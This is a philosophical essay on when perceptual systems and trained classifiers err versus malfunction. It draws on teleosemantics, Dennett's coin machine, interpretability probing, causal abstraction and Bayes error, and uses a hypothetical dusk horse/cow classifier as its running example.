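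The transplanted bacterium's magnets work just as they did in its original habitat, so it does not malfunction in the strict sense. Whether it misrepresents anything depends on what the alignment of its magnets represents.

| What the alignment represents | A bar magnet draws the bacterium upward | Someone moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of water with little oxygen | Misrepresents | Misrepresents |
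| The direction of the earth's magnetic north | Misrepresents | Represents correctly |
| The direction of the local magnetic field | Represents correctly | Represents correctly |

Dretske concluded that it is indeterminate whether the bacterium's function is to find oxygen-poor water or to follow the magnetic field. Its ancestors avoided oxygen by following the field, so any selection for finding oxygen-poor water was also selection for following the field. A second sense would not resolve this, because if the bacterium could also find oxygen-poor water by the dimness of the light, its internal state might mean "magnetic north or dim light".

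Dretske's solution was to argue that if an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signs that its state could represent instead, so the state must represent the distant thing. Loewer objected that the animal stops learning when it dies, and the list is then complete. The proposal also seems to imply that no inborn perceptual state can be mistaken, and by 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content.

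Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look instead at whatever uses the signal. In an example from *Teleosemantics*, a vervet monkey's leopard alarm represents a leopard because the monkeys that hear it run up trees, which helps them survive when there is a leopard. This approach gives a definite answer about the transplanted bacterium. It misrepresents, because swimming in the direction of the magnets serves it only if there is less oxygen that way.

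*The identification and interpretation of fossil magnetotactic bacteria* (2008) describes many magnetotactic bacteria as growing best in a narrow range of chemical conditions, often where oxygenated water meets water without oxygen. For those bacteria, "away from oxygen" is too simple a statement of the function. *North-seeking magnetotactic Gammaproteobacteria in the Southern Hemisphere* (2016) reports bacteria that swim north in their own southern habitat, so doing so is not always harmful.

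One could also deny that the bacterium represents anything, in which case it neither misrepresents nor malfunctions after the transplant. That is reasonable for a bacterium, but a theory of content must still explain why people who see a chair across the room represent the chair rather than the light it reflects. The transplant does show that an intact system can do what it always did and still come to harm because its surroundings differ from those that shaped it.

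### Matthen's three sources of failure

Matthen's 1988 paper sorted the failures of sensory systems by their source, and Ganson describes the three resulting types. First, the system may be damaged from birth or by injury or disease, or temporarily impaired by a drug or by looking at one thing for too long. Second, it may meet conditions to which it is not adapted, such as a stereoscope, which creates an illusion of depth from flat pictures. Third, normal misperception arises from imperfect cues. For example, a viewer with healthy eyes in normal surroundings can mistake a white surface in red light for a red one.

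Philosophers disagree about which failures are malfunctions. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Monothematic delusions are misfunctioning beliefs*, follows Millikan in reserving "malfunction" for faults in the device itself. She says that an intact device "misfunctions" when it fails because conditions are wrong for it. For example, a heart misfunctions while it is in a cold box on its way to a transplant, and so do the belief-forming mechanisms of someone who believes a misprint in a good encyclopedia. Floridi and colleagues used "misfunction" differently, for a bad design that affects a whole product type.

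| Source of the error | Is a part broken? | Ganson's term | Rubner's term | Sullivan-Bissett's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Yes | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Conditions to which the system is not adapted | No | Malfunction | Malfunction | Misfunction |
| Imperfect cues in ordinary conditions | No | Malfunction | Not a malfunction | Misfunction, if the misleading cue counts as an abnormal condition |

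The "if" in the table comes from Millikan's sense of "normal". For her, normal conditions are those that explain how a mechanism historically performed its function, however rare they are. Red light may be common and still not be among the conditions that explain why colour vision was useful.

Much of the disagreement between Ganson and Rubner is about the meaning of "malfunction", and anyone who knows both definitions can translate one verdict into the other. Both accept that the viewer's eyes are intact, that the surface is white and that the viewer sees it as red. Ganson finds it reasonable to speak of malfunction because colour vision has not done its job. Rubner rejects the term because the viewer's visual state can still carry information about red surfaces and nothing in the conditions is abnormal.

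Part of the disagreement is substantive, because some theories use "malfunction" to define what a state represents. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it when the system is in its normal environment and not malfunctioning. If an eye that sees a white surface as red under red light is not malfunctioning, then white surfaces in red light are among the normal causes of the "red" state. The state then means "red, or white in red light", so the eye has made no error. Rubner uses this to argue that such theories cannot allow for normal misperception. A theorist who avoids this result by calling the case a malfunction needs an independent reason for doing so.

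The choice of term also affects how people respond. Sullivan-Bissett cites Justin Garson's observation that biomedical researchers who call a trait malfunctioning often mean that it is a suitable target for treatment. If the mechanism is sound, it may make more sense to change its surroundings.

John Haugeland thought that biology could not support a distinction between malfunctions and mistakes. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most yellow ones in their region are poisonous. If a healthy bird rejects a rare harmless one, he argued, we have no grounds to say that it took the butterfly for a poisonous one, since its response can mean nothing beyond what normally triggers it. Toribio replies that the species uses yellow as a sign of poison, so the bird has made a mistake without malfunctioning. She calls this "mindless misrepresentation" and separates it from errors for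 which someone is answerable. She contrasts the bird, which could not have done better, with a logician who should have. The logician knows that London is larger than Paris, learns that Paris is larger than St. Louis, and still asserts that St. Louis is larger than London.

Toribio's distinction fits the dusk classifier well. In the training region, its mistakes about cows come from an imperfect cue in ordinary conditions. On the cattle farm, they come from conditions it is not adapted to, although the picture and the computation are the same. The classifier is not answerable for its mistakes in either place, but the people who installed it may be.

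### Whether the toad makes a mistake

Frogs and toads have been the standard test case since 1959, when Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues published recordings from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* quote their remark that a frog can be fooled "by any moving small object". A frog will snap at a lead pellet if it moves like an insect. The frog's vision has made an error if the state that triggers the snap represents food, but not if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, even though the pellet is useless to the frog.

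Karen Neander defended the second answer in 1995 and later supported it with research on toads, which Egan summarises in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. Toads turn towards long, thin things that move in the direction of their length, as a worm does. Three kinds of cell carry signals from the retina, but none responds in the same pattern as the toad. That pattern appears only in a class of midbrain cells called T5-2, whose activity leads directly to the turn. Neander argued that T5-2 activity represents a moving worm-like thing, because the cells respond selectively to such things. Food that doesn't move like a worm leaves them inactive. To explain how the toad's vision works, a scientist needs to know which visible features the cells detect, and being nutritious is not a visible feature.

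On Neander's view, a healthy toad that snaps at a worm-like dummy makes no visual error, though it could make one if, for instance, brain damage made the cells respond to the wrong shapes. Her choice of content therefore ties visual error closely to malfunction in this case, whereas a theorist who chooses "food" will find many errors in healthy animals. A theory that starts from the signal's users, like Millikan's, favours "food", since snapping benefits the frog only when it catches food. The history of selection doesn't obviously decide between "food" and "small, dark, moving thing", because where frogs don't encounter pellets, states with either meaning lead to nearly the same snaps and the same number of meals.

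Egan thinks that Neander has the content right but that selection doesn't determine it. The researchers found out what the T5-2 cells respond to and what they cause, and they would have needed the same facts whatever the toad's ancestry. Egan takes the standard of correctness from the mathematical function that a system computes, so identifying a miscalculation or a malfunction doesn't require knowing the system's history. If an adding device receives 57 and 43 and goes into the state that stands for 99, it has miscalculated. If damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned without miscalculating.

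This is a good account of computing incorrectly, but many of these errors occur when the computation is correct. The coal heap in sunlight looked pale even though the visual system divided correctly. Calling that result wrong requires a link between the computed number and the actual surface. Egan accepts that a full explanation of vision must also include facts about the normal environment. Those facts explain why the computation usually helps the animal, but they don't determine whether a particular failure to help is an error of vision.

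The same choice applies to the dusk classifier. An engineer who studied only its responses could reasonably report that its "horse" output at dusk detects dark four-legged silhouettes. Under that description, it makes no mistakes on the cattle farm. People call its answers wrong because they use them to learn about horses.

### Burge's objection

Burge also uses the distinction between accuracy and usefulness to object to teleological theories, which he thinks confuse the two. A trait fulfils its biological function by contributing to survival and reproduction, and accuracy need not contribute to either. Someone may see accurately that a star is reddish and gain nothing by it.

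The oversensitive predator detector shows how much accuracy and fulfilling a function can differ. Suppose a predator causes one in every hundred rustles in the grass, and an animal loses one unit of energy by fleeing and a thousand by ignoring a predator. Over a hundred rustles, an animal that always flees loses 100 units and one that never flees loses 1,000. An alarm that goes off at every rustle therefore serves the animal well, even though it is wrong 99 times out of 100. If accuracy were the same as fulfilling a function, the alarm would have to be either accurate every time or a biological failure.

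Few teleological theorists need to accept that equation. They can hold that the alarm's function fixes what it represents, and that its accuracy on a given occasion depends on whether a predator is there. In the 99 false alarms, the state does not indicate what it has the function of indicating, even though having such an alarm benefits the animal. Similarly, in Millikan's example, the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though nearly all of them fail to do so. A theorist can also argue that selection favoured accuracy itself in perceptual systems, since over many generations animals with more accurate perception often fared better.

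Burge's objection therefore refutes the simple equation but doesn't show that function plays no part in what a percept represents. The objection also affects how to interpret an error rate, because a detector that is usually wrong may still have exactly the right settings, given how much harm each kind of error does. Judging whether it does requires knowing those harms. Ganson raises a related objection about animals whose senses sacrifice some accuracy to gain speed or save energy, and he uses an ideal observer to measure how much accuracy they lose.

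### Errors that happen every time

Teleological theories have most trouble with a state that is wrong whenever it occurs. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that colour experience may be like this. Objects may not have the colours that people see in them. If so, everyone's colour experience would be wrong in the same way all the time, even without damage, unusual conditions or misleading cues. Such experience could still be useful, because a person can pick out ripe fruit by a colour it doesn't have, as long as ripe fruit always seems to have that colour.

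Rubner's paper on spatial misperception gives examples that don't depend on any theory of colour. In experiments by Nundy and colleagues, people rotated a line until it appeared to continue one arm of an angle. Their placements implied that they saw angles of 30° as about 33° and angles of 150° as about 147°. Hibbard and colleagues found that people judge an ellipse whose height is 0.87 times its width to be a circle. The natural explanation for the misplaced line is that people see the 30° angle as larger than it is. This conflicts with the view that a state represents what normally causes it. Under normal conditions, an angle of 30° causes the visual state that is supposed to represent 33°, so on that view the state represents 30° and there is no error.

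Rubner's remedy is to loosen the link between a state and its cause. The state may represent 33° if its normal cause is within some margin of error of 33° and there is a suitable explanation of why the match is only approximate. The margin alone doesn't settle the content, since an angle of 30° is within three degrees of both 33° and 27°. The explanation of the mismatch has to settle which angle the state represents.

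Neander denies that colour vision is in error. She accepts that it represents ways of reflecting light, which objects certainly have. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, object that these properties don't resemble one another as colours do. Violet looks more like red than like yellow, but surfaces that look violet and surfaces that look red each reflect light more like yellow-looking surfaces than like each other. They add that introspection reveals reddish and bluish qualities but nothing about reflectance. Ganson would call a sensory state wrong only when its being wrong helps to explain why someone did badly at a task, and a colour error that everyone makes and that harms nobody explains no such failure.

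This seems the right policy for colour, but it doesn't explain away the angle cases, because there people do badly at a task. The angle cases also show that being consistent is a poor defence against being wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is still wrong, and everyone can agree about that because the maker marked the dial in kilograms.

### Dennett's coin machine

Daniel Dennett argued in the 1980s that the states of a mind have no more meaning of their own than the readings on a dial that someone else marked. He began with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, and so do some metal slugs. People call its response to the slugs a mistake because its designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

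Dennett then imagines that someone ships the machine to Panama. The United States made Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 on the same metal blanks as its own quarters, so a standard machine cannot tell the two coins apart. In his account, if a local drinks company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection, and an American quarter is now a kind of slug. If the machine arrived by accident and nobody has yet put it to use, its first acceptance has no meaning. The inside of the machine is the same in both cases.

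Dennett expected most philosophers to agree about the machine but to resist applying the same reasoning to people, as he did next. He asked readers to imagine a robot built to protect a sleeping owner for centuries. It might plan, learn and form alliances, but its states would still get their meaning from the owner's purposes. Natural selection, he argued, made humans in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes. On this view, what a human's states mean depends on what selection favoured them for. Where that history supports two interpretations equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct, so there might be no answer to whether the frog's vision detects flies or small dark things.

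Dennett's opponents included Fodor, Burge and Dretske. They held that when someone looks out of the window and thinks "horse", there is a fact about what that person thinks that doesn't depend on an interpreter. Dretske's idea about learning was meant to explain where such facts come from. Fodor pointed out that this explanation requires a moment when learning ends and errors begin to count, and that any such moment is arbitrary. His objection weakens one account of these facts but doesn't prove that there are none. Dennett's comparison is also disputable, because natural selection, unlike a robot's owner, has no intentions.

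The argument applies to a classifier however that dispute is resolved, because both sides agree about artefacts. Their agreement doesn't make every verdict arbitrary. A plain metal slug is the wrong thing for the machine to accept in both countries, and a cow is not a horse before or after the move to the cattle farm. But the move can change whether a false label is a failure. If the farmer only wants to know when a large animal is standing in the road, a classifier that falsely labels a cow "horse" has still done what the farmer needs.

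## What a trained model is supposed to do

Dennett's coin machine got its purpose from the people who built it and the people who put it to use. A trained classifier also has builders and users, but none of them wrote the rule it follows. The developers of the dusk classifier supplied pictures and labels, and training produced the rule "silhouettes are horses". So the classifier's function could come from what training rewarded, what its designers specified, what its users rely on it for, or the role that each internal part plays in the rest of the network. Whether its errors on the cattle farm count as defects depends on which of these determines its function.

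### Four sources of a function

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the labels. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that this is enough to give a network functions. On their account, the function of a configuration of weights (the network's adjustable numbers) is its role in lowering the loss. The dusk classifier's rule lowered the loss on silhouettes as far as any rule could, and it gives the same answer to the same picture on the farm, so it is still doing what training favoured it for.

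A designer's specification may set a different standard. If it requires the classifier to label any horse or cow correctly, the classifier falls short on the farm, and it already fell short on one silhouette in twenty before the move. If it requires 95% accuracy on dusk pictures from this region, the classifier meets the specification, which doesn't cover the farm. Many specifications for learned models consist of little more than labelled examples and a target score, so people are left to argue afterwards about which places the examples were supposed to represent.

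Users also have their own purposes for a model. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) lists three possible sources of an AI system's purpose, without choosing among them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. The last comes closest to reliance. A farmer who counts cattle with the classifier is relying on it for something it does badly. But reliance alone isn't enough to give the classifier a function. If someone uses the classifier's answers to bet on football and loses, the classifier hasn't failed at anything. Reliance seems to count only if the maker invited it or could have expected it.

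The role of an internal part is what it contributes to the network's behaviour, regardless of its history or what anyone wants from it. Suppose one unit in the dusk classifier activates for every dark four-legged shape and switches the answer to "horse". Its role is to make the network answer "horse" for those shapes, and it does this perfectly on the farm.

| Source of the function | What the dusk classifier is supposed to do | Does it fail when it calls a cow on the farm "horse"? |
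|---|---|---|
| Training | Give the answers that lowered the loss on the training pictures | No |
| Designers' specification | Label any horse or cow correctly | Yes |
| Designers' specification | Reach 95% accuracy on dusk pictures from the training region | No, because the farm is out of scope |
| Users' reliance | Count the cattle | Yes |
| Role of an internal part | Turn dark four-legged shapes into the answer "horse" | No |

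The label is false in every row. The rows differ only over whether the false label is also a failure.

### Training as a form of selection

The "no" in the table's first row is open to challenge, because 5% of the training silhouettes were labeled as cows, and the loss rose each time the classifier called one of them a horse.

A small calculation shows what became of those penalties. Let *p* be the probability that the classifier gives to "horse" when it sees a silhouette. A common loss charges −ln *p* when the animal is a horse and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is a cow, so the average loss on silhouettes is

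*L* = −0.95 ln *p* − 0.05 ln(1 − *p*).

Training changes *p* through a score *z*, where *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − 1 for a horse and *p* for a cow, which gives −0.05 and 0.95 at *p* = 0.95. Each cow therefore pushes the score down 19 times as hard as each horse pushes it up, but there are 19 horses for every cow, so the pushes cancel and training stops there with the classifier still answering "horse".

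Training penalised the rule for every dusk cow it labelled "horse", but kept the rule because it got the horses right. That gives some support to reading the answer as "horse", with mistakes, rather than "horse, or cow at dusk". If no cow had appeared at dusk in the training pictures, the two readings would have given the same training loss, and training would give no reason to prefer either.

This matters in practice for people who study the insides of networks. They often look for an internal feature that is active when, and only when, a particular thing is present, such as a horse. If the feature is also active for some cows, it appears to represent both animals, but it may represent only horses and respond to those cows in error. Recording what the trained network responds to can't show which is true. If functions come from selection, a researcher would also have to find out what training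 penalised.

#### Where the likeness to evolution holds

Selected-effect theories of function require a process that keeps some traits because of what they do, and training is such a process. Goldstein and Levinstein note one difference from natural selection, which is that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. They think this doesn't matter for function, since with either process we can speak of a goal and of normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That seems right, because a heart would still have its function even if mutations turned out to be biased towards better hearts.

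A function also doesn't need a biological history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that functions can also come from learning and design, once feedback has stabilised successful behaviour. Shea developed this view partly in answer to a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate has no history, so on a strictly historical theory nothing in its head has a function. Shea accepts that this is true at first, but holds that functions appear as the duplicate interacts with its surroundings and learns from the results.

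The equivalent for a classifier would be a corrupted disk that happened to contain exactly the dusk classifier's weights. Nobody trained that file, so it has no function from training, but a farmer who installed it would have the same complaint about the same cows. History may explain how a function arises, but the farmer's complaint doesn't depend on it.

#### Where it fails

A more serious difference is that the loss scores whole outputs. Imagine a larger classifier that detects whether a picture contains a horse. One of its units is active for horses and gates, another for horses and wheelbarrows, and the network outputs "horse" when both are active. As long as no picture shows a gate and a wheelbarrow together, every output is correct. The loss would have been the same if the first unit had been active for horses and tractors. Training therefore selected the pair of units for detecting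 horses, but did not select either unit for doing so.

Natural selection also acts on whole animals, so this can't be the entire difference. But hearts recur over many generations in animals that vary in other ways, and better pumping helps nearly all of them. A network's parts usually change together in a single training run, and what a unit does may change along the way. Some weights also have no effect on the loss and stay close to their random starting values.

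Training is more discriminating than evolution in one respect. At each step, it computes for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Evolution doesn't evaluate an animal's genes individually in this way. But this calculation only shows how a weight affects the loss given the current values of the other weights, and a weight that helps lower the loss may not have a function anyone could name. Researchers therefore have to examine each network to find out whether a given feature has a function like "detect horses". The dusk classifier's final answer has a much stronger claim to such a function than any unit inside it, because the loss function compared that answer directly with the label.

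#### When the feedback changes

Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that trains a program to predict which borrowers will default. The developers then change the feedback so that each mistake counts in proportion to the money it loses. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old program wrongly approves five loans, each losing $20,000, while the new one wrongly approves only one such loan but turns away twelve good applicants, each worth $1,000 in interest. Mistakes rise from 5 to 13, but their cost falls from $100,000 to $32,000.

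Cappelen and Dever suggest that the error rate hasn't really gone up, because the program used to detect defaults and now detects costly defaults, so its "yes" has changed its meaning. But the new program may, more simply, still be predicting defaults, with a different threshold for saying no. The oversensitive predator alarm was likewise well set, given the harm that each kind of error did, even though it was wrong 99 times in 100. The program's developers could check whether its internal estimates still follow the probability of default. If they do, the twelve applicants got a false prediction that happened to suit the bank, and redefining "yes" would only hide the error.

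In a later version of the story, the feedback is the bank's overall financial health, and nobody knows any longer what the program detects in an application. Cappelen and Dever compare the answer "loans that improve the bank's health" to the reply of a human adviser who, when asked for his method, says he picks the loans that are good for the bank, which gives the reason for his rule without stating the rule. Similarly, saying that the dusk classifier "lowers the loss" doesn't explain what it detects.

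The gap between what training rewards and what people want is especially wide for language models. In the main stage of training, the loss measures how well a model predicts the next word of existing text. A model that completes a sentence with a popular myth may therefore have predicted well, and its answer is an error only by the standard of someone who wanted the truth. Replying to a related worry, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text. A system that tracks some physics can more easily continue a physics textbook. This makes it plausible that training selects for some internal states that track facts, but the loss still measures prediction rather than truth.

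### Prediction and correction as standards

One way to define a mistake without referring to the history of training is to call a state mistaken when it leads the system to predict badly. Suppose the dusk classifier also had to predict what a torch would show a second later. If its "horse" state led it to expect a plain brown coat and the torch revealed black and white patches, the state would be mistaken by a standard that doesn't depend on a designer. If the state led it to give each coat the right probability, "horse or cow at dusk" would be a fair description of the state, and it would not be mistaken.

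Unlike the standards in the table's first and last rows, this standard gives different results for the two places. In the training region, the classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.95, and 95% of the silhouettes are horses, so the probability is accurate even though some silhouettes turn out not to be horses. On the farm it still gives 0.95, but only 20% are horses, so the prediction is bad.

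The proposal works best for systems that predict their own later input, such as a network trained to produce the next frame of a video, because their training already includes comparing predictions with outcomes. A classifier that returns one word makes no further predictions, so someone else has to decide what "horse" implies about later input. Calling a prediction false also assumes that it has a definite content, which is what the proposal was supposed to explain. Comparing the prediction with the next input reduces this problem, because the content then concerns only what the sensor will register.

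On another proposal, a response is a mistake if later feedback will remove it. If a friend points out the horns and the observer stops calling such animals horses, the earlier response was an error all along. This proposal handles a case that past selection cannot, in which neither the observer nor any ancestor had ever encountered a cow at night. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) mention a similar idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, citing the philosopher Cameron Buckner. On this view, if the larger system treats a response as an error and tends to correct it, the corrected behaviour can serve as an ideal for the present behaviour.

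The dusk example raises a problem for the standard that whatever future feedback removes was a mistake. If the operator labels some of the farm's silhouettes and retrains the classifier on them, the best value of *p* becomes 0.20, so the new rule is to answer "cow" every time. Retraining has removed the answer "horse" for both cows and horses, so by this standard, calling a real horse a horse was a mistake. Friends who correct one case at a time don't produce this result, because each correction is attached to a particular animal. Retraining adds the corrections up and selects the rule with the lowest total loss. The standard also doesn't apply to a model whose weights are permanently fixed, unless one asks what feedback would have done.

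### Evidence from inside the network

Philosophers can argue about these standards without looking inside a network. Researchers who do look inside can record and change anything they find, which gives them a great advantage over biologists. What such an experiment shows depends on how one defines "represents".

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "represent". In the loosest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. In a stricter sense, the information must also be usable, meaning relevant to some task and in a form that another part of the system could plausibly read. In the strictest, the system must actually use the information, so that changing the state changes what the system does.

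If information alone determines what a state represents, the disjunction problem returns. People often see faces in electrical sockets, and Baker and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that a brain area for faces responds to both in the same way. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents "face or socket" and is always right. Once the researcher assumes a task, such as recognising other people, the response to a socket becomes a misrepresentation. But the researcher chose that task, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing at this level settles a disagreement about which task is relevant. When the question is how the brain actually uses a state, a misrepresentation is a state that helps to cause a particular failure by affecting behaviour as if something were there that isn't.

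Researchers usually show that a network contains usable information with a probe, a simple program trained to read some fact off the network's internal values. To show that the network uses the information, they have to change those values and see how its output changes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. Probes could tell from the model's internal values whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probes might have been working out the position themselves from a record of the moves. So the researchers altered the internal values to change a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when those moves were illegal on the real one. The model was then using a false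 representation of the board to predict moves.

The distinction between usable and used information also helps determine whether an error is a limitation. Suppose a slightly better camera preserved a faint trace of horns in the dusk pictures. If a probe could find that trace in the classifier's internal values while the classifier still answered "horse", the classifier would have the information but not use it, so the picture couldn't be blamed for the error. In the original example, no probe could succeed because the silhouettes of horses and cows are identical. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the information may be present in a form the probe can't read.

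Geiger and colleagues say that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can misrepresent. In their main example, a child or a network sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs are of the same kind, both matched or both mismatched. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match, does the same for the second, and compares the results. To show that a network implements this algorithm, researchers look for internal variables that correspond to its steps, then test whether changing a variable in the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm.

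Suppose a network fits the algorithm except for one mismatched pair, which puts it into the state that normally goes with a match, and it gives the wrong answer. Judged by this algorithm, the network seems to have misrepresented that pair. A second algorithm, identical except for a built-in exception for that pair, fits the network perfectly, and by that description nothing has gone wrong. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring a less accurate description. They offer two reasons for this preference: the system's tendency to correct the exception, and the possibility that simpler algorithms generally predict better what a system will do next.

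These considerations favour different descriptions of the dusk classifier. Suppose again that half the pictures are taken at dusk and that the classifier makes no mistakes in daylight. The simple description, "it detects horses", is wrong about 2.5% of the pictures in the training region and 40% of those on the farm. The more complicated description, "it detects horses by day and any dark four-legged shape at dusk", is right about all of them. In the training region, one might well prefer the simple description and call the exceptions mistakes. But anyone who wants to predict the classifier's behaviour on the farm should use the complicated one, under which it makes no mistakes. Distribution shift thus makes the errors more frequent while weakening the case for calling them misrepresentations. This suggests that we need different descriptions for predicting a model's behaviour and for judging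 it.

Researchers can also find too many algorithms in a network. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 proof of this by Sutter and colleagues. If researchers may use translations of any complexity between the network's values and an algorithm's variables, then under mild conditions a network that performs a task counts as implementing every algorithm for that task. Probing for correlations has a similar weakness. Landau and Keren report a 2026 result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more chance correlations between internal activity and outside properties. A match between a network and an algorithm is better evidence when the translation is simple and the match holds on inputs that the researchers did not use to find it.

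### Whether a learned program can malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot malfunction because all copies of a program share one design. A well-designed car may still have bad brakes because a worker fitted them badly or they wore out, and it then performs worse than its design allows. A copy of a program can't fall short of its design in this way unless the hardware fails.

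The argument still holds quite well for learned models if "the program" means a finished set of weights. The weights are a list of numbers, and every copy of the list works equally well. The dusk classifier on the farm is no worse than its copies elsewhere, and any of them would make the same errors at that site.

The argument that software can't have manufacturing faults runs into trouble with trained networks because it's unclear what counts as their design. Developers design the network's structure, the loss and the training procedure, and they choose the data, but they don't design the weights. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data can produce different networks. Cappelen and Dever note that these networks can then draw different distinctions among new cases. If the design is the training procedure, each trained network is more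 like an individual casting from a mould, and one can turn out worse than the others, which is very close to a manufacturing fault.

Models that keep learning after installation weaken it further. Two copies that start out identical and then learn on different farms will come to behave differently, and one may get worse at a task that both could once do. De Haas and Houkes argue that too many people and processes shape modern software for its designer to have complete control, and this applies even more to these models than to ordinary programs.

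The dusk classifier still isn't malfunctioning. Every training run on those silhouettes would end at the same rule, because no other rule does as well on them, so this classifier isn't a faulty copy. But the second half of the argument, that any failure not due to hardware must be a design error, does change. The developers may have asked for the right thing and used a sound procedure on data that were accurate for their region. If anyone made a mistake, it was probably whoever moved the camera without checking what lived on the farm.

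### Normality defined by internal mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposal associated with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defines normal outputs without referring to purposes. By this definition, an output is normal if the model produces it for the same internal reasons as its outputs on training inputs. Researchers would first need to explain how the network's parts combine to give its answers in training. They would then check whether that explanation also accounts for the model's answer to a new input.

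Checking a model's reasons is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer to do it. Imagine a model that uses a camera to report whether a painting is still in a locked room. In training, it reports "present" because light from the painting reaches the lens. One day a thief tapes a photograph of the painting in front of the camera, and the model again reports "present". A person looking at the camera's image might not notice any difference. But if the network processed the photograph differently, perhaps because the edge of the tape activated parts that had played no role before, a check on its reasons could raise an alarm that a check on its answers would miss.

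An output can be normal in this sense but false. The dusk classifier, for example, calls a cow on the farm "horse" by the same route it used in training. An output can also be abnormal but true, as when a smear on the lens triggers the answer "horse" by an unusual route while a horse happens to be standing there. Abnormality is close to malfunction in the strict sense, but it applies to single outputs, and an undamaged network can produce an abnormal output when an input is strange enough.

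Much depends on how finely we describe the classifier's reasons. In both places, its reason for the label is that the picture contains a dark four-legged shape. Training produced this rule because such shapes are nearly always horses in the training region, which is not true on the farm. But that is a fact about the region, and nothing in the network represents it. A check of only the network's internal reasons would therefore pass every false label on the farm.

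## Errors that the available information makes unavoidable

The dusk classifier doesn't represent how many horses live near the camera, so inspecting the network can't show whether it should have done better on the farm. Another way to judge it is to compare its error rate with the lowest rate anyone could have reached with the same information.

### The ideal observer and the Bayes error

To work out what an ideal observer would do, according to Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, a researcher has to specify how common each state of the world is, what observations each state produces, and what each kind of mistake costs. The rest is calculation. Given an observation *x*, the ideal observer chooses the answer *a* with the lowest expected loss, which is

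Σₛ *L*(*a*, *s*) P(*s* | *x*),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world and *L*(*a*, *s*) is the cost of answering *a* when the state is *s*. If every wrong answer costs the same, the best choice is the most probable state.

The **Bayes error** is the error rate of an ideal observer for whom all mistakes cost the same. Its best guess about an input *x* is wrong with probability 1 − max P(*y* | *x*), where the maximum is over the possible labels *y*. Averaging over inputs gives

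Bayes error = Eₓ[1 − max P(*y* | *x*)].

No rule that uses only *x* can do better on that distribution, however much data or computing power went into finding it.

At dusk, every input is the same silhouette, so the average that defines the Bayes error has only one term. The Bayes error is 1 − 0.95 = 5% in the training region and 1 − 0.80 = 20% on the farm, where the best rule is to answer "cow" every time. Of the classifier's 80% error rate on the farm, 20 percentage points are therefore unavoidable, and the other 60 arise because the classifier has no information that the mix has changed.

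Kersten and Mamassian distinguish two ways an observer can fall short of the ideal. It can fail to use some of the information in the stimulus, or it can use all of it but set its threshold for choosing an answer in the wrong place, which they call a response bias. The classifier uses all the information in the silhouette, so the extra 60 points are entirely response bias.

This division applies to error rates, not to individual animals. Out of 100 silhouettes on the farm, the classifier mislabels the 80 cows and the best rule mislabels the 20 horses, so they have no errors in common. Every error on a cow was avoidable, but only by a rule that mislabelled the horses instead.

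The Bayes error also depends on what counts as input. Suppose one classifier handles equal numbers of silhouettes from the training region and the farm. Overall, 57.5% of the silhouettes show horses, so the lowest possible error rate from silhouettes alone is 42.5%. If each picture comes with the name of the site, the lowest rate falls by 30 percentage points, to 12.5% (the average of 5% and 20%), even though the name doesn't identify any particular animal.

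In a laboratory, experimenters generate the stimuli themselves, so they can calculate the best possible performance exactly. Kersten and Mamassian point out that outside the laboratory, checking the assumed probabilities against the real world can itself be a significant problem. Nobody can calculate P(*y* | *x*) for every possible photograph of an animal, so a claim that a real classifier has reached the Bayes error nearly always rests on an estimate.

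### Errors that an ideal observer shares

Ganson holds that a perceiver's performance is deficient only if it falls short of the relevant ideal observer's. He counts errors that the perceiver shares with the ideal observer, other than by coincidence, as limitations rather than deficiencies, because he sees no standard of perceptual performance that an ideal observer could fail to meet.

Some limitations of human vision come from the body. For example, the brighter a light on a wall is, the more its intensity has to change before people notice. Human vision seems to track proportional changes in intensity, and Ganson argues that registering every change isn't its function. Other limitations come from missing information, and no improvement to the eye would remove them.

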